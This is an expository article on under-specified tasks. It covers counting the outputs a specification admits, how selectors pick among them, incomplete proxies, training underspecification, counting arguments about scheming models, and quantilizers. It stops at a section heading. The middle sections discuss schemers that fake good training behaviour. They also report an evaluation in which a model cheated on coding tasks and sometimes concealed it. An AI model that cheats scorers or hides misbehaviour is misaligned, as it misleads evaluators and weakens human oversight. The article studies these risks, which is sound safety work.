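# Under-specified AI behaviour and the number of outputs that satisfy a specification

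## Specifications and the outputs they admit

A specification is a condition that separates the acceptable outputs of a system from the unacceptable ones. Programmers write specifications for functions, and engineers write them for network protocols. Requests to a language model are specifications too, though usually loose ones. Most specifications leave something open. A request for a poem about the sea has many satisfactory answers, as does a request to tidy a folder of files. Something outside the specification, here called the selector, determines which answer the system gives. The selector may be chance, a habit the model acquired in training, or possibly an aim of the system's own.

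A task is under-specified when its specification admits outputs that differ in ways its author cares about. For example, a model asked to tidy a folder may delete a file that the owner wanted to keep. Under-specification predates language models. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written software, programmers rarely read the code of a library they import and instead rely on a short description and many unwritten assumptions about how it behaves. A language model, by contrast, has to infer what the person meant.

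### Counting what a specification admits

Formally, a specification has two parts. A precondition P(x) marks out the valid inputs x. A condition Q(x, y) holds when y is an acceptable output for x. The admitted set is then

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)},

that is, all the outputs that satisfy the specification for the input x. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, use these same pieces for programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its written specification, and they distinguish four cases by the size of A(x). A specification is strong if it has at least one valid input and admits exactly one output for every valid input. It is weak if it admits more than one output for some valid input, infeasible if it admits nothing for some valid input, and vacuous if no input is valid at all. Note that a specification can be weak and infeasible together, with five outputs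 for one input and none for another.

Sorting gives an example of each. There are 1,000 lists of three digits from 0 to 9. Suppose that every such list is a valid input and that the only condition on the output is "a list of three digits in ascending order", with repeats allowed. Then 220 of the 1,000 lists qualify, whatever the input. A function that always returned 0, 0, 0 would meet the specification. This mistake is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum* contains a sorting test that checks only whether each element of the result is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

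The usual fix is to require that the output also be a rearrangement of the input. *Loop invariants* (2012) uses both conditions, that the output is sorted and that it is a rearrangement, to specify several sorting algorithms. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) contains a short proof that only one output satisfies both. Two sorted rearrangements of the same list must both begin with its smallest element. Removing that element from each leaves two sorted rearrangements of a shorter list, so the same argument applies until the lists are empty.

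For the input 3, 1, 3 the counts come out as follows.

| Condition on the output | Outputs admitted for 3, 1, 3 | Case, over all 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 220 | Weak |
| Rearrangement of the input | 3 | Weak |
| Ascending order and rearrangement | 1 | Strong |
| Strictly ascending order and rearrangement | 0 | Infeasible |

The last row fails because a strictly ascending list cannot contain the digit 3 twice. It fails for the 280 of the 1,000 inputs that have a repeated digit and works for the other 720, so a few trial runs might not reveal the fault.

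Changing the precondition to "the three digits add up to more than 27" makes the specification vacuous. No three digits do, so no input can make a program fail, and every program satisfies the specification. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes how a similar problem can arise by accident. The requirements "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q" can both be met only if P is never true. The paper's remedy is to require a proof that some input satisfies P.

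Counts of outputs get large quickly, so it helps to take their logarithms. The bits of freedom that a specification leaves for an input are log₂ of the number of outputs it admits. With no condition, the freedom is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. "In ascending order" leaves log₂ 220, or about 7.8 bits, so it removes only about 2.2 bits, although it sounds like most of what sorting is. A strong specification leaves zero bits. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, measure the freedom removed and call it the specificity of the task. When all outputs are equally likely, specificity equals the log of the number of possible outputs minus the log of the number of acceptable ones.

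Each independent yes-or-no choice that a specification leaves open doubles the number of outputs that satisfy it, adding one bit of freedom. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a trip and leaves 20 of these choices open, such as whether the ticket is refundable or whether to include a bag. The request admits 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bookings. If the traveller then settles one of the choices, 524,288 remain. Real choices are seldom fully independent, and every dependence lowers the count, but it still grows steeply as more choices are left open. Wagner and colleagues point out that a colour image of only 250 by 250 pixels has 1.5 million bits of freedom before any description constrains it.

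Something similar happens when the request is for a function rather than a single answer. If the specification says only that the output must be in ascending order, a function from three-digit lists to three-digit lists has 220 permissible outputs for each of 1,000 inputs. So 220¹⁰⁰⁰ functions satisfy the specification, a number with 2,343 digits, and exactly one of them sorts every input correctly.

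### Differences that matter and differences that do not

The number of outputs that satisfy a specification does not show whether the differences between them matter to anyone. If names are attached to the digits, the input becomes a list of records: Ana 3, Ben 1, Cai 3. When the records are sorted by digit, Ben comes first, but Ana and Cai tie. Both "Ben, Ana, Cai" and "Ben, Cai, Ana" are in ascending order and are rearrangements of the input, so the specification that was strong for plain digits is weak for records. Larger ties allow more outputs, so five records with the same digit can be arranged in 120 orders. *Loop invariants* avoids this by assuming a total order, in which one of any two different elements always comes first.

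Usually this is harmless. If the reader only wants the low digits at the top, either list will do. But if the digit is a grade of urgency and a clinic calls its patients in list order, the choice between the two lists decides who waits longer. The specification is equally weak in both settings, but the task is under-specified only in the clinic. A programmer can require tied records to keep their input order, which brings the number of outputs back to one.

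Wagner and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they use "underspecification" for both cases. They call it indifferent when the speaker would accept any of the outcomes, and pragmatic when the speaker has preferences that the words leave out. In the pragmatic case, the speaker may have a definite result in mind and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. The speaker may also be delegating, like a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" but would object to some ways of doing it. Or the speaker may discover a preference only after seeing a result that violates it.

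In their formal treatment, a task has explicit constraints, which the description contains, and implicit ones, which the user expects the system to respect anyway. The explicit constraints alone determine the admitted set of the written specification. The task is under-specified, in the sense used above, when that set contains outputs that break an implicit constraint. The definition is less useful in the case of the late-discovered preference, because the person who wrote the request could not have listed the missing constraint beforehand, however careful the wording, and inspecting the request would not have revealed it either.

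When the output is a computer program, we have to decide when two outputs count as different. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, are different texts that compute the same function. Even the strong sorting specification admits infinitely many outputs if y is the program's text, but it admits only one if y is what the program returns. Silva and colleagues count behaviour, meaning the values a program returns and any stored data it may change. They attach to each specification a machine-checkable certificate that it is strong or weak.

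Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a programming language around the same choice. People write only specifications, a language model supplies the code, and a verifier accepts a function only with a proof that its specification admits one output per input. The model is still free to vary how the code is written and how fast it runs. This freedom is usually welcome, since a faster program with the same results is better. But Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that code could be slow on purpose for certain inputs, and that in cryptography small differences in timing can reveal secrets. A specification that tightly constrains returned values may constrain running time very little, and whether this matters depends on who can measure the running time.

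Some looseness of this sort is designed into a language. *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism* (Kamburjan and Wasser, 2022) describes how the programming language C leaves open the order of certain evaluations. If two parts of an expression have no effect on each other, either order gives the same value. If both parts change the same variable, the results can differ, so a proof that the program is correct has to cover every permissible order.

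### Mis-specification, ambiguity and vagueness

Under-specification is one of several ways a specification can fail its author, and distinguishing them matters because they need different fixes.

In mis-specification, the specification excludes the intended output or ranks it low. A programmer who wants a list sorted in ascending order but writes "descending" has written a strong specification, because it allows only one output for each input, but that output is wrong for almost every input. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares such failures in machine learning to the story of King Midas, who received exactly what he had wished for. Silva and colleagues note that their certificates concern only the specification, so one certified as strong may still require behaviour that nobody intended. However, if a task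 has a single correct answer for each input, a weak specification cannot have captured it fully.

Outputs can be ranked when a specification uses a score-function, a function that grades outputs, instead of a yes-or-no condition. Suppose a list earns one point for each neighbouring pair in which the right-hand digit is larger. For the input 3, 1, 3, the intended answer 1, 3, 3 earns one point, while the wrong answer 1, 2, 3 earns two. A specification of "at least one point" admits both answers, but "the highest score possible" excludes the intended one.

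A specification can also admit too many outputs while excluding some that are wanted. "Strictly ascending order" alone admits 120 lists but excludes 1, 3, 3. Adding conditions can reduce the 120 but can't restore an excluded output. To admit 1, 3, 3, someone has to relax or replace a condition.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one reading. "Put these in order" may mean ascending or descending order. Either reading is a strong specification when combined with the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, but the instruction still allows two outputs for most inputs because it does not specify which reading is intended. Someone has to choose a reading, and adding detail that leaves both open, as in "put these in order carefully", does not help.

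In practice, ambiguity and under-specification often occur together. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines the natural-language documents that define how computers on a network communicate. These documents may permit several readings or omit a case altogether, and the paper analyses both problems by counting the possible next states for a given state and action. A step is well specified if there is exactly one next state, and it is a gap if there is none. If there are two or more, it is a fork, and two programs can behave differently while both conforming to the document.

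Omissions are easier to miss in a condition on outputs, where they rule nothing out, than in a rulebook of steps, where an unwritten case leaves no step to follow. Henniger and colleagues warn that programmers misread an "if" without an "else" in their language as an instruction to do nothing otherwise, when it leaves the output unconstrained.

A specification is vague when the border between outputs that satisfy it and outputs that don't is unclear. If a user asks for a list that is "nearly in order", 1, 3, 2 presumably qualifies and 3, 2, 1 does not, but 2, 3, 1 is hard to place. The condition Q has no definite truth value for that list, so the set of admitted outputs has no definite size. Vagueness is common in everyday language. Wagner and colleagues give the example of "at 3 o'clock", which allows a few minutes either way unless someone adds "exactly". Stipulating a border, such as "at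 most one swap of neighbours away from ascending order", makes it possible to count the outputs again.

### Where the question arose

Software engineers have long treated looseness as useful, because an early design is supposed to leave things open and a notation that forces every detail too soon gets in the way. *An Algebraic View on the Semantics of model Composition* (2014) describes loose semantics, an approach that earlier specification languages such as Spectrum and Z also take, in which a specification means the whole set of systems that have the required properties. Adding information to the specification makes this set smaller. On this view, a weak specification is unfinished, and people finish it as they work.

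The alignment researcher Tor Økland Barstad's series of posts *AGI-assisted Alignment* considers whether people with a superintelligent system that did not share their aims could still end up with one that did. They cannot count on such a system to choose in their interest among the outputs a specification allows, so it is important to know what the specification leaves open. In notes from 2023, Barstad defined a specification as having "wiggle-room" if two outputs that satisfy it contradict each other. When the outputs are functions, two approved functions contradict each other if they give contradictory answers for even one input. The definition also covers score-functions, for which his example of a threshold is "scores at least 80% as high as any other output". He proposed several ways to reduce wiggle-room, including function-builders, which are restricted kits of parts from which a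 system must assemble any function it proposes.

A specification with more bits of freedom does not necessarily have more wiggle-room. A request for a proof of Pythagoras' theorem admits any number of valid proofs, but it has no wiggle-room because none of them contradicts another. If a specification admits both "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a certain number is prime, it has wiggle-room despite leaving only one bit of freedom. Barstad wants to obtain answers that people can trust, and for that purpose contradiction looks like the better test, because harmless variety in wording and method does not affect it.

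Counting outputs only requires telling whether two of them are the same, but finding a contradiction requires knowing which claim each output expresses. A sorted list or a deleted file expresses no claim by itself. The two orders of Ana and Cai contradict each other if the list answers "Who should be seen first?", but are compatible if it answers "Who has the lower digit?".

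## How the number of admitted outputs affects the risk of unintended actions

A loose specification causes harm only if it admits a harmful output and the selector picks it. Let A be the set of admitted outputs for some input, and let D be the outputs in A that the specification's author would regard as harmful. The risk is the probability that the selector picks an output in D. This probability depends on A, D and the selector, so the size of A alone does not determine it.

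### Chance, habit and aim

Suppose a folder holds 20 files. Sixteen are copies of one contract and the other four are worthless. The owner asks an assistant to tidy the folder without saying which files it may delete. The assistant can keep or delete each file, so the request admits 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. The owner would accept almost any of them, but not the 16 in which the assistant deletes every copy of the contract and either keeps or deletes each of the four worthless files.

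If the selector chooses uniformly at random, the risk is |D|/|A| = 16/1,048,576, or 1 in 65,536. The owner of a single folder could reasonably ignore that risk, but a company whose assistant tidied a million such folders should expect to lose about 15 contracts.

A trained model is more likely to produce some outputs than others. If w(D) and w(A) are the total weights it gives to the outputs in D and A, the risk is w(D)/w(A). Suppose the assistant deletes each copy with probability 90%, independently of the rest. It then deletes all 16 copies, and loses the contract, with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%. If it deletes each copy with probability 10%, the risk falls to 1 in 10 quadrillion, even though the request and the folder are the same. In practice, deletions are rarely independent. For example, an assistant that always checks for a remaining copy before deleting one would never lose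 the contract.

The remaining possibility is that the system has an aim. If it aims to get rid of the contract and can recognise the outcomes that do so, it is certain to pick one if D has any members, so a thousand copies would protect the owner no better than sixteen. An aim can also protect the owner, since a system that aims to preserve the contract will avoid D as long as A contains anything else.

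A selector that aims at harm is the extreme case of one that habitually favours it, and the preference needs relatively few doublings to get from one to the other. If outputs are selected at random, the odds of a harmful outcome are 1 to 65,535. If a slight preference doubles the weight on every harmful outcome, the odds double. Sixteen doublings make them about even, and ten more make them about a thousand to one. Rarity is therefore weak protection against a selector that favours harm, because ten extra doublings offset making harmful outcomes a thousand times rarer.

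Adding conditions to the request changes these risks in ways that the number of outcomes does not predict. The table is for the habit of deleting each copy with probability 90%.

| Request | Outcomes admitted | Harmful outcomes | Risk under chance | Risk under the habit | Risk under the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the folder | 1,048,576 | 16 | 0.0015% | 18.5% | 100% |
| Tidy it and delete the worthless files | 65,536 | 1 | 0.0015% | 18.5% | 100% |
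| Tidy it and keep at most one copy | 272 | 16 | 5.9% | 36% | 100% |
| Tidy it and keep at least one copy | 1,048,560 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Admitting fewer outputs reduces risk only when the excluded outputs include enough of the harmful ones. Telling the assistant to delete the worthless files removes four bits of freedom but doesn't change any of the risks. The sensible instruction "Keep at most one copy" removes nearly 12 bits, but it makes losing the contract much more likely under chance or habit because most of the outcomes it excludes were safe. "Keep at least one copy" removes far less than a thousandth of a bit and eliminates the risk under all three selectors.

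Often nobody knows which kind of selector is at work. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the assistant has the harmful aim, and that otherwise it picks at random. The total risk for the plain request is then about 0.1%, some 66 times the risk from chance alone, and nearly all of it comes from the harmful aim. Barstad's test for wiggle-room suits this situation because it checks whether a specification admits any contradiction at all, regardless of how many. Quantilizers are instead meant to keep the selector close to chance by choosing at random among high-scoring outputs.

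### What optimisation does to the things left out

A system can favour harmful outputs simply because they score highest. If the score-function omits something that people value, the highest-scoring outputs may be the ones that sacrifice it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that an optimiser will often give extreme values to the variables its objective leaves unconstrained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this happens. In their model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. To represent limited resources, the model requires a function C, which increases with every attribute, to stay at or below zero. The person gives a robot a proxy, a scoring function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot keeps changing the world until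 the proxy is as high as possible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the robot has no aim of lowering the unmentioned attributes, because they take up resources it can use to raise the proxy.

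One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

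Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked the system at the halfway point would have concluded that the proxy was working well.

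The loss in this example is modest because squaring makes negative amounts use as much of the resource as positive ones, so the neglected attributes stop at zero. A starting state worth less than 14.1 would have led to a gain. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns unlimited losses. Its condition is that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers total value to any chosen level. The condition is met, for example, if the value each attribute adds per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows, values and resource use add up across attributes, and the resource needed to increase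 an attribute never gets close to zero.

An example with two attributes shows how the loss from an incomplete proxy depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Let x be clicks and y well-being, let x + y be at most 0, and let the total value be −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). At x = y = 0 the value is −2. A system that maximises x pushes y down to its floor. If the floor is −10, the value ends at about −1,024, and if the floor is −20, it ends at about −1,048,576, even though the proxy is equally incomplete in both cases.

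The theorem applies to a robot that pursues a fixed objective to completion in a world where attributes compete for resources. A system that stops early, or whose neglected variables cannot fall far, may do more good than harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In one, the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But someone has to make sure that a large set of attributes stays constant, even though nobody has listed them.

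In the other, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the person can guarantee no better than zero gain, which they get by switching the robot off at once, because the robot might trade a huge loss in an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can do better by always naming the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the recommender example, those are revenue and engagement at first. They lose that advantage when all four attributes reach 5, and the person should stop then. The guarantee also requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

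Some older experimental evidence supports the idea that better optimisers produce worse results when their objective is incomplete. *Law Informs Code* (2022), a study of legal methods for AI alignment, quotes a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often get a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

### Training as a specification

Training a model also involves satisfying a specification. The developers want a model that performs well on held-out data, which are unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. Many models meet that condition, and the training procedure selects one of them.

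D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought this problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same held-out performance. A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period T in days. (They write D for the period, but D already denotes the harmful outputs here.) Early case counts can be used to estimate only the growth rate, β − 1/T. This rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.6 and T = 2 and when β = 0.15 and T = 20, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. Under the standard equations, though, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 1.5% with the first pair and 30% with the second.

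For large neural networks nobody can write down the admitted set, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values. They checked that the copies performed about equally on held-out data, then stress-tested them on different kinds of input. Fifty copies of an image classifier all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of how accurate it would be on pixelated ones.

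They found something similar in language. They used five separately pretrained copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, to make 100 models that judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The models were about equally good at this but differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

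The spread between copies distinguishes under-specification from mis-specification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so every well-trained copy should learn to use them. If copies perform differently on the stress test, the training data cannot have determined which behaviour they learned.

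Models have grown far larger since 2020, so these numbers are now of historical interest. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing the seed explores only part of the admitted set, and that limit still applies. All fifty image classifiers did badly on pixelated photographs, and their scores fell within a fairly narrow range. Retraining shows which models a pipeline tends to return, but not how many others would have passed the same test.

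### Whether counts give probabilities

Alignment researchers have made a more ambitious argument of the same form, in which training leaves the model's goal open. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that performs well because it wants what training rewards must have a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because doing well in training now would serve any of them. On this argument, more schemers than non-schemers satisfy the training specification, so training will probably produce a schemer.

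Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully endorse it. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner from the fact that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, which is little help unless we know which food Bob likes. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He estimated a probability of about 25% that the ordinary training methods of the time would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme.

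The 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* draws a stronger conclusion about systems able to carry out large scientific projects, such as curing cancer. It predicts that these systems will keep pursuing outcomes despite many new obstacles. It argues that training on behaviour leaves open many possibilities for what such a system ultimately pursues, so by default the system will pursue something unintended.

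Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 functions fit all the examples. In the terms used earlier, the task starts with about 1.4 billion bits of freedom and the examples remove about 14,000 of them. Almost every remaining function gives wrong answers on almost every unseen sum. If counting functions gave probabilities, the network would almost certainly have learned one of these, but such networks do generalise to sums they have not seen.

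Training can also reach the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, often with bad networks close by. D is large and easy to reach here, but the selector gives it very little weight.

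Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of 50%. They also doubt that a model has a separate goal component that training could fill with any goal. In their view, describing a model's goals is a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour, which training shapes directly. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

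*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make the point about dividing up outcomes. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it passes through a random point on a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the word "random" does not specify which. A count therefore needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possibility gets, and for a trained model the measure has to come from how training works.

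The most substantial reply came from the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who accepted this point in comments on Belrose and Pope's essay but argued for a corrected version of the argument. A network is a long list of numbers, and different lists can compute the same function, so their version counts lists instead of functions. As a simplified example, suppose a model is a string of ten bits. A function that needs only three bits to describe leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 strings produce it, while a function that needs all ten has just one. Counting strings therefore favours simple functions and predicts that networks generalise. The parody then fails, but the argument about goals still holds if most strings produce unintended goals.

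Another commenter asked what counting adds once the possible rules are weighted by simplicity, and pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in a simple video game. An agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. The agent in the game was far too simple to scheme, and the reply to the commenter is that a capable schemer would do well in the extra episodes whatever it wanted, so they could not weed it out.

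Simplicity may not count much for or against schemers. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, so fifty bits are enough to single out any one of them. A goal that is simpler to point to therefore saves at most fifty bits, which is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters. He also mentions that schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether the time has come to act, which counts against them.

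Belrose and Pope are right about the strict argument. A count of functions or goals does not give a probability, just as the number of harmful outcomes in the folder gave the risk only if all outcomes were equally likely. But their own figure of 0.1% does not follow from this. Generalisation to held-out data shows that the selector does well on the behaviour that developers test. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies that agree on that behaviour can differ on things nobody tested, and a schemer would by definition do well on the test. Something like the hazy version of the counting argument remains, and it is stronger the less anyone knows about the selector.

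Arguments about the space of "all possible minds" do little to reduce that ignorance. In the discussion of the 2026 post, one commenter argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of that space under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers actually train models, which seems the right way to discount them.

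### Models that satisfy the scorer in unintended ways

The counting argument is meant to predict, among other things, whether a capable system picks outputs that a scoring procedure accepts but its designers did not intend. Researchers can observe this in current models. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

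METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one treats those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
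|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual practice) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The top and bottom rows cover the same model and outputs, but their figures differ more than twentyfold because they specify success differently. The middle row is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. The model therefore usually cheated on those tasks, whatever fraction of the possible solutions involved cheating.

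Only some of this cheating is due to under-specification. When a task forbids a strategy and the model uses it anyway, the written instructions exclude the output and only the automatic scorer admits it. Exploiting a bug that the instructions never mention is a clearer case of under-specification. METR's definition covers both, and its published figures do not separate them. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges instances of cheating, so the finding does not rest on METR's judgement alone.

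The kind of selector that produced these results is harder to identify. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often models cheat, as one would expect if the selector were a habit. It also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which at least suggests something more like an aim. But METR was mainly measuring capability, and a strong habit could produce the same rate of cheating as an aim that favours the same outputs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the post. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

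METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour. Fewer detected cases could mean that training had produced a better selector, or that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

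## Choosing at random among satisfactory outputs

When nobody knows what selects a system's outputs, one option is to choose at random among those that satisfy the specification. An assistant that tidied the folder at random lost the contract about once in 65,536 attempts, while one that aimed to lose it always succeeded. With random selection, a large admitted set can be an advantage, as long as few of its outputs are harmful. A search for the highest-scoring output lacks this protection, because a harmful output may score highest.

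### Quantilizers

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known design of this kind in 2015. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that has any probability under γ.

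MIRI's example of a dangerous maximiser is a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose human traders would choose a plan that causes a crash one time in a million, and a quantilizer draws from the top 1% of their plans, ranked by profit. Let p(a) be the probability that it picks plan a. This is γ(a)/q for plans in the top fraction and zero for the rest. (A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than γ(a)/q.) So for every plan

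p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of plan a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a crash has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, which is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The risk is that high only if every crash-causing plan is in the top 1% by profit. If none of them is, the risk is zero. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans cause crashes or how badly the score misjudges them.

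No other method can offer the same guarantee with a higher expected score. If a method gives some plan more than 100 times its base probability, it breaks the guarantee whenever all the hidden harm falls on that plan. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under this cap by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* regards this optimality result as the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour.

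Adding a bonus for human-like actions to the score does not give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system that maximises the combined score still tends to settle on a single action, and if that action causes hidden harm, the system causes that harm every time.

The best value of q depends on how large the hidden costs are. Suppose that under the base distribution, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the hidden cost averages half a point.

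| q | Average score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

Going from 10% to 1% adds 4.5 points of score but allows 45 more points of hidden cost. If people's own actions had an average hidden cost of 50 points or more, imitation would give the best guarantee.

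The bound also assumes that whatever the score omits can only make an action worse. Suppose the score omits large benefits of some human actions and large harms of others, and these roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions because they score low and keep the harmful ones. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if the omitted effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, either imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

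Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, an agent trained to maximise a flawed score did well on that score and badly on the real goal. The quantilizers did better than these agents, but only one, with q = 1% in the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the ideal version.

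Best-of-N sampling, a simpler related method, draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A harmful output can be chosen only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times its base rate. With N = 100 and a base rate of one in a million, the limit is again 1 in 10,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that best-of-N is still vulnerable when a learned score matches real quality only on typical outputs, because the highest-scoring output may be atypical. The paper proposes lowering the scores of outputs that the scoring model is uncertain about.

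### Many choices in a row

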